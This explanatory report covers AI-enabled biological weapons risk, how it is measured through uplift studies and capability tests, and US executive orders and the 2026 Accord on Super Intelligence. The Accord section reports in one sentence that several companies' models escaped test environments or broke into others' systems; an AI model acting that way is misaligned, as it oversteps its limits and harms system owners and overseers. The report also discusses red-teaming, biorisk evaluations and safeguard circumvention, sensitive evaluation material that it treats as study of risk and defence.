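# AI and biological weapons: the risk of misuse, how it is tested, and what United States executive orders have done about it

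## How AI could bear on biological weapons, and what an executive order can do

A biological weapon is a bacterium, virus or other living agent, or a toxin from a living source, that someone releases on purpose to harm people, animals or crops. Several states built such weapons in the twentieth century, and a few terrorist groups have tried to, mostly without success. Artificial intelligence entered the discussion around 2023, when the public could already use chatbots that explained advanced biology and specialized models were starting to design new proteins. People fear that such systems could help someone design or acquire a weapon they otherwise could not. Congress has not passed a law giving federal agencies broad authority over AI, and much of the American government's response has come through executive orders, which are a president's written instructions to those agencies.

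### From intent to harm

To carry out a biological attack, someone must plan it, obtain biological material, do the laboratory work, produce the weapon in a usable quantity and form, and release it. Failure at any of these stages stops the attack.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) models a chain of this kind by multiplying probabilities. The chance that the whole attempt succeeds is the chance of passing the first stage, times the chance that someone who has passed the first will pass the second, and so on. The paper gives the formula for cyberattacks and uses the same structure for biology.

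Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a person has a 90 percent chance of passing each of four stages but only a 1 percent chance of passing the fifth, the laboratory work. The whole attempt then has about a 0.66 percent chance of success. An AI system that made the four easier stages certain would raise that to 1 percent, while one that only raised the chance of passing the laboratory stage to 10 percent would raise it to about 6.6 percent. The effect of AI help therefore depends heavily on which stage it improves, and a model can be very good at the easier stages without changing the overall chance of success much.

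Past biological weapons programs ran into trouble at different stages. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, notes that the Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo had a virologist with a doctorate and access to relevant written protocols, but he still could not get the laboratory work to succeed. The Soviet and Iraqi programs struggled to coordinate large teams in secret. The United States developed biological weapons in the 1960s but never put them in its war plans, because they had a short shelf life and might have harmed friendly troops. Writers on AI cite the cult's failure most often, because it suggests that instructions alone are not enough. They call the missing element tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put in writing.

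### Three kinds of AI system

General chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Claude, run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text. Sandbrink points out that, unlike a search engine, a chatbot can combine many sources, pitch an explanation at a beginner, and raise things the user did not know to ask about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on risks from general-purpose AI, accepts that the relevant information is already on the internet, but claims that chatbots let novices find and understand it faster than they could by searching.

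Biological design tools, a term Sandbrink introduced, are a different sort of model. They learn from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and help design new proteins or other biological agents. They produce designs on a computer. Researchers call this *in silico* work, as opposed to work in a "wet lab", where people handle physical material. Someone still has to make the designed molecule, and it may not work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI-generated designs often fail to function as intended, although testing them is still much quicker than producing designs by hand.

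Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. They can run other software, including design tools, and some can send instructions to laboratory robots. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes autonomous laboratories that run experiments with little or no human participation. Agents matter here mainly because a person who couldn't operate a design tool may be able to ask an agent, in ordinary English, to operate it. How much difference that makes in practice is unclear, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little research on it.

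### Two separate worries

AI could raise the risk of biological attack by letting more people do what experts can already do, or by letting experts do something worse than anyone has managed before. Sandbrink drew this distinction in 2023, arguing that language models would mostly widen access, while design tools would mostly increase the greatest harm possible. If both advanced together, more people could cause that greater harm. He also allowed that the distinction might not last, since design tools good enough to produce working designs without laboratory testing would widen access too. He wrote at the time that all this was largely speculative.

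Three years later, there is more evidence but no agreement about who gains most from AI. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard study, that capabilities once confined to state programs are increasingly available to new actors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is still debated whether harmful capabilities mostly speed up experts or enable people with little expertise.

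Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, think that how much AI helps someone make a biological weapon depends on who is using it. A lone individual gains information and troubleshooting but still has to do the physical work. An organized group can do more with the same information because its members can pool skills and equipment. States gain less relative to what they can already do, though a modest improvement may matter more for them. Chan and colleagues also suggest that someone with basic university training in biology may benefit more than a complete novice, because that person asks better questions and can tell when an answer is wrong. On how severe the harm could be, they report that no published study has yet taken a new human pathogen from AI design to laboratory confirmation.

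The two worries call for different precautions. The worry about wider access concerns chatbots, which have very many users, most of them harmless, while the worry about a higher ceiling of harm concerns specialized tools and a much smaller number of skilled people.

### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much better a person performs a task with an AI system than with only the resources they had before, usually the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes it as a reduction in the expertise, time or resources that a person needs. In an uplift study, one group has the AI system and another does not, and researchers compare the results. Since a realistic trial could break weapons law, researchers often set harmless tasks that call for similar skills.

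Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what people can already get without it, so its size depends on what counts as already available. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial, with no laboratory work, in which the developer of a new model called Beam tested whether it helped novices with a plan more than Kimi K3, a model already available. By this measure, a model could be very helpful to a would-be attacker and still carry little marginal risk if the older model was just as helpful. This reasoning is sound for a single release but less reassuring over a series of them. If each developer compares its model with the latest rival, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one that no single comparison would reveal.

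The danger depends on both measures. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm as the number of attempts in a year, times the chance that each succeeds, times the harm from each success. The table applies the first two terms to two imaginary populations, and all its figures are made up.

| | Attempts a year | Chance of success without AI | Chance with AI | Expected successes a year without AI | With AI | Added by AI |
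|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few untrained people, tenfold uplift | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Many people with some skill, 10 percent uplift | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The tenfold uplift adds less than one success in a thousand years. The 10 percent uplift adds one in a century, about eleven times as much, though a small study would probably miss it. An uplift figure therefore means little without the base rate and the number of people it applies to.

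The other terms can change too. Sandbrink suggests that more people will try a laboratory feat if AI makes it look more achievable. If the first group grows from ten to a hundred, its total rises to 0.01 successes a year, and AI has then added almost as much there as in the second group. Harm per success matters most when the worst case is a pandemic. At a million deaths each, 0.0009 extra successes a year comes to 900 expected deaths a year. This is why two people can agree that an attack is very unlikely and disagree about whether to worry. Wider access raises the number of attempts and the chance of success, and a higher ceiling raises the harm. Nobody has reliable values for these terms. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a numerical danger threshold for biology and concluded that there was too little evidence to support one.

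### The law that already exists

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since March 1975, commits its members never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. It has 189 member states, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs. The treaty binds governments, and Article IV requires each of them to take any national measures needed to prohibit and prevent such weapons on its territory.

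Congress made biological weapons a crime in the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989. Under section 175 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, anyone who knowingly develops, acquires or possesses a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon can go to prison for life, as can anyone who attempts or conspires to do so. A lesser offense, with a maximum sentence of ten years, covers knowingly possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. Prosecutors can therefore act well before anyone releases an agent. But both offenses depend on knowledge and purpose, and the provisions set no safety rules for a laboratory, DNA supplier or AI developer acting in good faith.

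The Federal Select Agent Program does set such rules for a short list of materials. In 1995, a microbiologist bought three vials of plague bacteria under false pretenses and was convicted of mail and wire fraud, according to the program's *About Us* page. Congress ordered a list of dangerous agents the following year and tightened the system after the anthrax attacks of 2001, which killed five people. The list now has 63 agents and toxins. A laboratory that wants to hold one must register and accept inspections, and the FBI checks each person who will have access. At the end of 2024, 230 organizations were registered and 8,902 people were approved for access, according to the program's annual report. The program knows of no confirmed theft from a registered organization since 2003.

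That is a good record for the items on the list. But AI could make the list less useful, because design tools may make it easier, as Sandbrink warned, to produce harmful agents that resemble no known pathogen or toxin.

The Congressional Research Service identifies no other overarching federal law outside the program that carries enforceable penalties on biosafety (which concerns accidents) and biosecurity (which concerns deliberate misuse). A mixture of narrower federal laws, official guidance and self-governance covers the rest, and it varies with the experiment and the agent. Executive orders have had to work within that mixture.

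### What an executive order can and cannot do

No statute gives presidents a general power to issue executive orders, though it is widely accepted that they have one. But an order has the force of law only if it draws on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated, as Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a primer for Congress.

The safest use of an executive order is to direct the executive branch itself. A president can tell one agency to write a technical standard, another to test AI models and a third to rewrite its policy on risky research. But an order cannot authorize spending beyond what Congress has appropriated, and it may not achieve its aim. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) cites President Obama's order, in his first week in office, to take steps toward closing the Guantánamo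 Bay detention facility. The facility was still open in 2024.

An order can also attach conditions to federal money. Much life sciences research depends on that money, so a condition on grants can change what many laboratories do. The orders since 2023 have used this method to influence how researchers buy synthetic DNA. But Congress holds the power to spend, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions* (2026) states that the executive branch may impose a condition only where Congress has delegated the authority to do so. Recipients must also have clear notice of the terms, and the terms must relate to the purpose of the funding.

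Courts enforce this limit. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that an executive order was unconstitutional because it withheld grants from cities with "sanctuary" immigration policies without authorization from Congress. But the limit is not always clear. When the Justice Department attached a similar condition to a policing grant, three appeals courts found that the department had exceeded its authority and a fourth found that it had not. Even a valid funding condition does not bind companies or individuals who take no federal money.

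To give orders directly to private parties, a president needs a power that Congress has already granted. One possible source is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president prioritize national defense contracts and allocate materials and facilities. President Trump used it in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants running during the pandemic. Where no such statute applies, an order that imposes new duties is open to challenge. In the leading case, from the Korean War, President Truman had ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to avert the effects of a strike. The Supreme Court struck the order down because neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress authorized it. An order requiring every AI developer to test its models for biological risk would raise the same question of whether the president had the authority to issue it.

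An executive order stays in force after the president who issued it leaves office, but the next president can revoke it with a signature, without consulting anyone. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. President Clinton revoked the order in 1993, President George W. Bush restored the requirement in 2001, and President Obama revoked it again in 2009. Congress can end such reversals by writing an order's terms into statute, after which only another statute can undo them.

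## What the executive orders have required since 2023

### Executive Order 14110, October 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covered many subjects, including privacy and immigration. One part addressed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". Some of its biological provisions applied to AI developers through the Defense Production Act, and others applied to laboratories through their research grants. The rest were instructions to federal agencies.

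Biden's executive order gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing or planning to develop a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a large, general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. The definition's first example was a model that made it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards. Since nobody could yet measure such an ability reliably, the order set temporary thresholds based on the computing power used in training, with a lower one for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

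Companies covered by the duty had to tell the government about their training plans, their security, and the results of their red-teaming, in which testers try to misuse a model to see what it will produce. NIST, the federal standards body, had 270 days to write guidance for these tests. In the meantime, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model made it easier for people outside governments to develop, acquire or use biological weapons.

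The order required developers to report the results of any tests they ran, but it did not require them to run any. A developer that had never tested its model for biological risk would have had no biological results to send. The order also did not let the Commerce Department hold back a model whose results looked bad. The government stood to learn what the tests had found, which mattered because in 2023 only the developers had that information.

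The Commerce Department relied on an unusual legal basis, a part of the Defense Production Act that lets officials demand information from companies to assess the industries that national defense depends on. The act's more familiar powers cover contracts and materials. It is arguable whether the power to demand information covers safety tests on a chatbot, and no court ruled on the question. The armed forces' increasing dependence on AI supports the case that it does, but Congress passed the act in 1950 with military production in mind.

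The Commerce Department sent developers a pilot survey in 2024, and that September it proposed a rule requiring them to report every quarter. It had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

The order also commissioned two studies. For one, the Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to produce these weapons and to recommend ways of overseeing the models. The department finished its report in April 2024 and published it that June. It warned that weaknesses in existing biological and chemical regulation, combined with wider use of AI tools, could make dangerous research outcomes, accidental or deliberate, more likely.

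The order also commissioned a second study, from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private body that advises the government on science. The secretary of defense had to sign a contract with the academies by February 27, 2024, according to a timeline of the order by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business association. The academies had a wider task than Homeland Security. Besides studying how AI could increase biological risk, they had to consider whether the government's own data on pathogens could help train dangerous models, and how AI could strengthen defenses. They published the study in March 2025, when the order was no longer in effect.

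The last provision concerned synthetic DNA and RNA, which laboratories order from specialist companies. Biden told OSTP, the White House science office, to write a framework by April 27, 2024 encouraging suppliers to screen their orders and customers. OSTP published it on April 29. Federal agencies that fund life sciences research then had to require grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that follow the framework. This regulated suppliers indirectly, since a company willing to lose federally funded customers could ignore the framework.

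Most of this work was finished on or close to schedule. The exception was the rule requiring regular reports, the only part that would have placed a lasting duty on AI developers.

### What the revocation ended and what it left

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, through section 2 of Executive Order 14148 (CounselStack, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). Three days later he signed another order, on American leadership in AI (Federal Register, 2025). It required his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order, and required agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any of those actions that hindered the new policy of American dominance in AI.

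Revoking an order cancels its instructions but does not by itself undo what agencies have done. Signed contracts remain binding, and published frameworks stand until someone withdraws them. The National Academies therefore completed their study, and the DNA screening framework remained in place for the time being. The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up within NIST in the weeks after Biden's order, also survived. In June 2025 the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it has continued to test models with their developers' agreement.

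The reporting duty lapsed. The Commerce Department had only proposed its rule, and without the order it had no instruction to finish the rule. None of the later orders described here has restored the duty. Since January 2025, the federal government has therefore depended largely on what developers choose to share or publish to learn about their models' biological abilities.

### Executive Order 14292, May 2025

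Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, on May 5, 2025. It mainly targets "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more easily spread and could have serious consequences for society. In it, Trump blames the Biden administration for allowing such work with too little oversight. The order's provisions cover research and DNA purchases, and none places a duty on AI developers.

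Some effects were supposed to be immediate. The order directs agencies to stop funding this research in China and other "countries of concern", and in any country without adequate oversight. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), also names Iran. In the United States, agencies had to suspend federally funded work of this kind at least until a new oversight policy was ready.

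The order then set three deadlines for OSTP:

- By August 3, 2025 (90 days), it had to revise or replace the 2024 framework on DNA screening.
- By September 2, 2025 (120 days), it had to revise or replace the government's 2024 policy on risky biological research.
- By November 1, 2025 (180 days), it had to produce a strategy for research done without federal money, along with a proposal for legislation wherever existing powers fell short.

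In the second of these, Trump ordered the replacement of the 2024 policy the day before it was due to take effect. That policy merged two older systems of review, one for research that others could misuse and one for work on pathogens that might cause a pandemic. Universities had prepared for it to take effect on May 6, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

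The order's third deadline is for draft legislation, which is close to an admission that grant conditions cannot bind privately funded laboratories.

Recipients of federal money face severe penalties. Every life sciences grant or contract must include a term in which the recipient agrees that compliance with the order is "material" to the government's decision to pay. That word comes from the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, under which a recipient who knowingly gives a false assurance can be liable for three times the government's losses. Private whistleblowers can bring the case. Agencies may also cut off current funding immediately and bar an offender from federal life sciences grants for up to five years. A violation by one researcher may count as a violation by the whole institution, so a university could in principle lose a large part of its research budget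 because of one laboratory.

These penalties are much stronger than anything in Biden's order, whose screening condition relied largely on suppliers attesting that they complied. But they do not apply to a company that trains a biological model with its investors' money.

In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological risks, welcomed some of the order's steps against misuse but found that it left crucial gaps. It also warned that the order threatened research that protects Americans from biological threats. This second concern is serious because scientists who develop vaccines and treatments sometimes need to know how a pathogen could change, and an overly broad ban would stop their work too.

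### The research policy of July 2026

OSTP missed its deadlines. New screening rules came only in 2026, and the policy on high-risk life sciences research that replaced the 2024 research policy came that July, about ten months late. The suspension of gain-of-function work was to last at least until the new policy was ready, so the delay also prolonged the uncertainty for laboratories whose projects might be suspended.

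The July 2026 policy leaves purely computational work largely unrestricted, which is its most important feature for AI. It covers a scientist who plans to alter a dangerous virus in a federally funded laboratory, but mostly doesn't cover one who only uses a biological design tool to work out such an alteration on a computer. The 2024 policy went little further, encouraging institutions to oversee some computational work but not requiring them to.

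There are good reasons to start oversight at the laboratory stage. A design on a computer cannot infect anyone, so starting there concentrates oversight on the stage where physical harm becomes possible. Computational biology is also an enormous field in which nearly all the work is harmless, and requiring review of every project that models a pathogen would slow research on vaccines and drugs.

That reasoning assumes that whoever makes the molecule will also be under oversight. But a design is an easily copied file, so one that a federally funded researcher produces without review could reach someone who has no federal funding and therefore no duties under the policy. The main remaining obstacles would then be the difficulty of the laboratory work and any screening by the DNA supplier. The exemption therefore matters little while designs are unreliable and the laboratory stage is hard, but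 it will matter more if either changes.

### The AI Action Plan, July 2025

The January 2025 order on AI leadership also asked for an action plan, which the White House published on July 23, 2025. Much of the plan concerns growth. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, summarizes it as encouraging innovation by removing regulations and lists biosecurity last among many other aims. The plan acknowledges that AI could give malicious people new ways to make harmful pathogens, and recommends three responses.

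The first is to require every institution that receives federal research funding to use DNA suppliers that screen both sequences and customers. Under the plan, the government would enforce this requirement and stop relying on suppliers' voluntary assurances. The second is a system for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers, so that a person turned away by one company could not simply go to the next. The third is for CAISI to work with security agencies and research institutions to build and maintain tests of AI models for national security risks. The plan also gives CAISI the lead in evaluating the most advanced models for these risks, including biological ones, in partnership with their developers.

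The plan is a set of recommendations with no legal force of its own, and its biosecurity items carry no deadlines. It still shows that the administration, which had just abolished compulsory reporting by AI developers, agreed with its predecessor that AI could make biological misuse easier and that DNA suppliers were a good place to stop it. The two administrations differ mainly over what to ask of developers, where the plan relies on partnership.

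### The AI order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, returned to the testing of AI models and kept it voluntary. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a White House ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological edge, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The opening section of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

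Biology is not one of the order's main subjects. In *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins identifies three principal areas: the cybersecurity of federal systems and critical infrastructure; a voluntary arrangement under which developers of the most advanced models engage with the government before release; and criminal enforcement, where the attorney general must prioritize cases such as the use of AI agents to obtain data unlawfully. The White House fact sheet issued the same day as the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), leads with cyber defense. Ten days later, Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) concluded that the policy was about cybersecurity and national security, not AI safety more broadly.

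The pre-release testing arrangement could still matter for biology. PBS reported that it allows the government to examine a new model's national security risks for up to a month before the public gets it. The National Security Agency runs the tests using classified benchmarks, according to *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), stresses that the order encourages but does not require developers to give the government and "trusted partners" early access, and that it includes an explicit statement that it is not intended to create a mandatory license or permit.

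A biological weapon is plainly a national security risk, so that phrase does not exclude biology from the review. But the benchmarks are classified, and the framework for the reviews was still confidential three months later. On September 9, 2026, a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework, arguing that a system for reviewing the most advanced models had to be public (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Publishing the dangerous questions used in the tests could help a developer train its model to pass, and could also help someone planning misuse. That risk is a much weaker reason to withhold the list of subjects the tests cover, which outsiders would need to know whether anyone checks for biological risk at all.

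Biden's order made reporting compulsory, but it would have given officials only the companies' own accounts of their tests. The 2026 order is weaker in that a company that expects a bad result can decline to take part. It may be stronger in that officials can examine the models of companies that do take part, and might find something a developer had missed or played down.

### The Accord of September 2026

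On September 29, 2026, Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House, after several had disclosed that their models had escaped test environments or broken into other people's systems. He signed two easily confused documents that day.

One executive order directs federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Trump also called on Congress to write the new term into law, according to Basu in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Neither account mentions any provision on biology or on testing models.

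The other document was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is not an executive order. It is a voluntary agreement that Trump signed with senior figures from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The text is about a page long. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of it, and describes four layers of control that each company must set up:

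- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, both in training and in use, in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats"
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended"
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the teams and auditors and sees that problems are dealt with

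Biosecurity thus appears by name, unlike in the main provisions of the June order. But the companies did not agree on which biological tests to run or what result would be bad enough to delay a release. The auditor also checks only whether a company's controls operate as the company intended, so a company that set itself a low standard for biological risk could still pass.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino notes, though the signatories accepted that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told reporters the agreement was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility, according to Basu.

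The accord covers six companies. It does not cover Microsoft, Amazon, foreign developers, or the university groups that build many of the specialized biological models. It is better suited to addressing concerns about chatbots than concerns about design tools, because most American chatbot users rely on a handful of companies.

### The task force and the December deadlines

To follow up the accord, the administration has a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter on October 15, 2026, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force also agreed to commission a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. One of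 the study's three subjects is "biosecurity and dual-use applications". This partly repeats what Biden asked of Homeland Security and the National Academies three years earlier, but the models have changed enough since then that a new assessment is reasonable.

One of the task force's vice chairs, Emil Michael, is to build a system through which AI companies give the government early warning of breaches, successful attempts to get around safeguards, and similar incidents. This would restore some of the reporting that stopped in January 2025. Biden's system covered companies' test results on a model's abilities, including abilities that nobody had yet misused, while the new one would cover incidents that had already happened. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

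The accord had no deadlines until December 3, 2026, when the task force met the six companies and the White House published a schedule. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments. By December 31, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date, according to a White House statement quoted by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

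It is less clear how much of this concerns biology. The part of the statement that Reuters quotes describes controls around "critical areas", but the only purpose it gives is to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the year-end roadmaps will cover both biosecurity and cybersecurity, but that nobody has defined the critical areas. A roadmap that left out biosecurity would be hard to defend, since the accord names it. The roadmaps are due within weeks and should settle the question.

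The schedule also sets no date for finishing an audit and no penalty for a company that misses a deadline. A company could meet every December commitment by appointing some staff, signing a contract and publishing a plan.

### Where each measure stands

The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Measure | Who had to do what | Power behind it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | AI developers to report biological safety tests to the Commerce Department | Defense Production Act | Lapsed; Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the reporting rule was final |
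| | Homeland Security to report on AI and biological threats | Instruction to an agency | Published June 2024 |
| | Defense Department to commission a National Academies study | Instruction to an agency | Published March 2025 |
| | OSTP to write a DNA screening framework for grant recipients' suppliers | Condition on grants | Published April 2024; Trump ordered its replacement in May 2025 |
| Executive Order 14292 (May 2025) | OSTP to replace the screening framework by August 3, 2025 | Condition on grants | Late; new rules came in 2026 |
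| | OSTP to replace the 2024 research policy by September 2, 2025 | Condition on grants | Late; new policy came in July 2026 and leaves computational work largely unrestricted |
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Agencies to enforce DNA screening, help suppliers share information and test AI models | None of its own | Recommendations without deadlines |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Developers may offer models for government testing up to a month before release | Voluntary | In force; tests classified, so their coverage of biology is not public |
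| Order on terminology (September 2026) | Agencies to write "super intelligence" for AI | Instruction to agencies | In force; no known provision on biology |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Six companies to set up controls, a safety team, outside audits and board oversight | Voluntary | First deadlines December 31, 2026 and January 31, 2027 |

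## The case that AI has made biological weapons easier to obtain

Both the Biden and Trump administrations have acted on the belief that AI could make biological weapons easier to obtain. The case for this has four premises: that AI models contain expert-level knowledge of biology, that people without training can use it, that a lack of knowledge used to hold such people back, and that an attack could do so much harm that even a small rise in its probability matters.

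Researchers can find out what a model knows by asking it questions, and they can test on a computer whether novices give better answers with its help. Only laboratory experiments can show whether better answers lead to better results with physical material. The premise that lack of knowledge was the barrier also depends on laboratory evidence, and there is much less of it.

### Who holds this view

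SecureBio, a nonprofit that builds tests of AI models' biological abilities, supplies much of the evidence and takes a stronger position than most. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, its scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that a lack of laboratory experience does little to prevent misuse.

Researchers at RAND, a think tank, and SecureBio reread transcripts from a 2025 laboratory trial in which AI had not significantly raised novices' overall success. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) blame part of that result on wrong advice from the models and suggest that newer models could help more.

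The leading AI companies take the risk seriously but consider it limited. Anthropic judges that its Mythos 5.1 model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It thinks, with some uncertainty, that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, the company decided as early as July 2025 to treat that product as highly capable in biology and chemistry. These statements are some evidence of the risk because companies have little commercial reason to call their own products dangerous, though they may gain from making them seem powerful.

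Raj Panjabi, who oversaw biosecurity at the White House under President Biden, writes in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* (2026) that an attacker still needs synthesized DNA, equipment and a laboratory, and that AI "has not yet dissolved those barriers". He is watching for evidence that someone without advanced expertise has used AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgment. He wants the government to decide now what it would do if that evidence appeared.

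### What the models know

The best-known evidence comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions, some with images, about practical work with viruses. SecureBio designed it to measure whether a model can help with laboratory problems, including working out why an experiment failed. The test focuses on methods with both peaceful and harmful uses and leaves out overtly hazardous material. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the questions are meant to be impossible to look up and often draw on tacit knowledge.

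A typical question lists several statements, and the person or model must pick out all the true ones. One mistake makes the whole answer wrong. With five statements, a random guess would be right about one time in 32, so scores that look low may still reflect real knowledge.

| Who or what took the test | Date of test or release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, in their own specialties, with the internet | 2025 | 22.1% |
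| OpenAI's o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | about 61% |

The rise began before 2025. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 and found that the best score on the test's text-only questions more than quadrupled over that period. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had outscored every expert who had taken the test.

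Models might be exploiting quirks in the questions, so SecureBio has written a second version that is harder to pass by shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61 percent on that version, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), but it did worse than earlier models on tests of molecular biology and of very specialized knowledge. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a model that gave experts meaningful help but still needed human input because of its limited judgment.

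The premise that models hold expert-level knowledge is therefore well supported, and it doesn't depend on laboratory evidence. But practicing virologists scored 22 percent, so success in the laboratory cannot require a high score, and a model that scores nearly three times as much is not three times as good at the work. The model also gets about four in ten questions wrong, and a novice may not know which answers are wrong.

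### What novices can do with that knowledge

A model's knowledge could still be of little use to a beginner who cannot judge its answers. Zhang and colleagues from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities tested this in a February 2026 study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They compared novices who could use several leading models with novices who had only the internet. The novices did all the tasks on computers.

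The study had two groups of participants. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and working without it. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding and design tasks. The researchers assigned each of these 47 to work either with AI or without it, and most did a single task. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. The models dated from the first half of 2025 and included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

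| Task set | What it covers | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology | With AI 27.7%, without 5.1%, experts 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work on pathogens of high concern | With AI 41.3%, without 10.4%, experts 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Standard laboratory methods | With AI 25.3%, experts 32.5%, models alone 49.2% |
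| World Class Biology | Rare specialist knowledge | Higher with AI than without |
| LAB-Bench | Skills used in biology research | With AI 42.2%, models alone 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | With AI 27.8%, best model alone 21.1% |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | Computational biology and laboratory automation | On one coding task, with AI 77.8%, without 16.7% |
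| Long-Form Virology | An extended design problem | With AI 53.4%, without 58.2% (statistically similar) |

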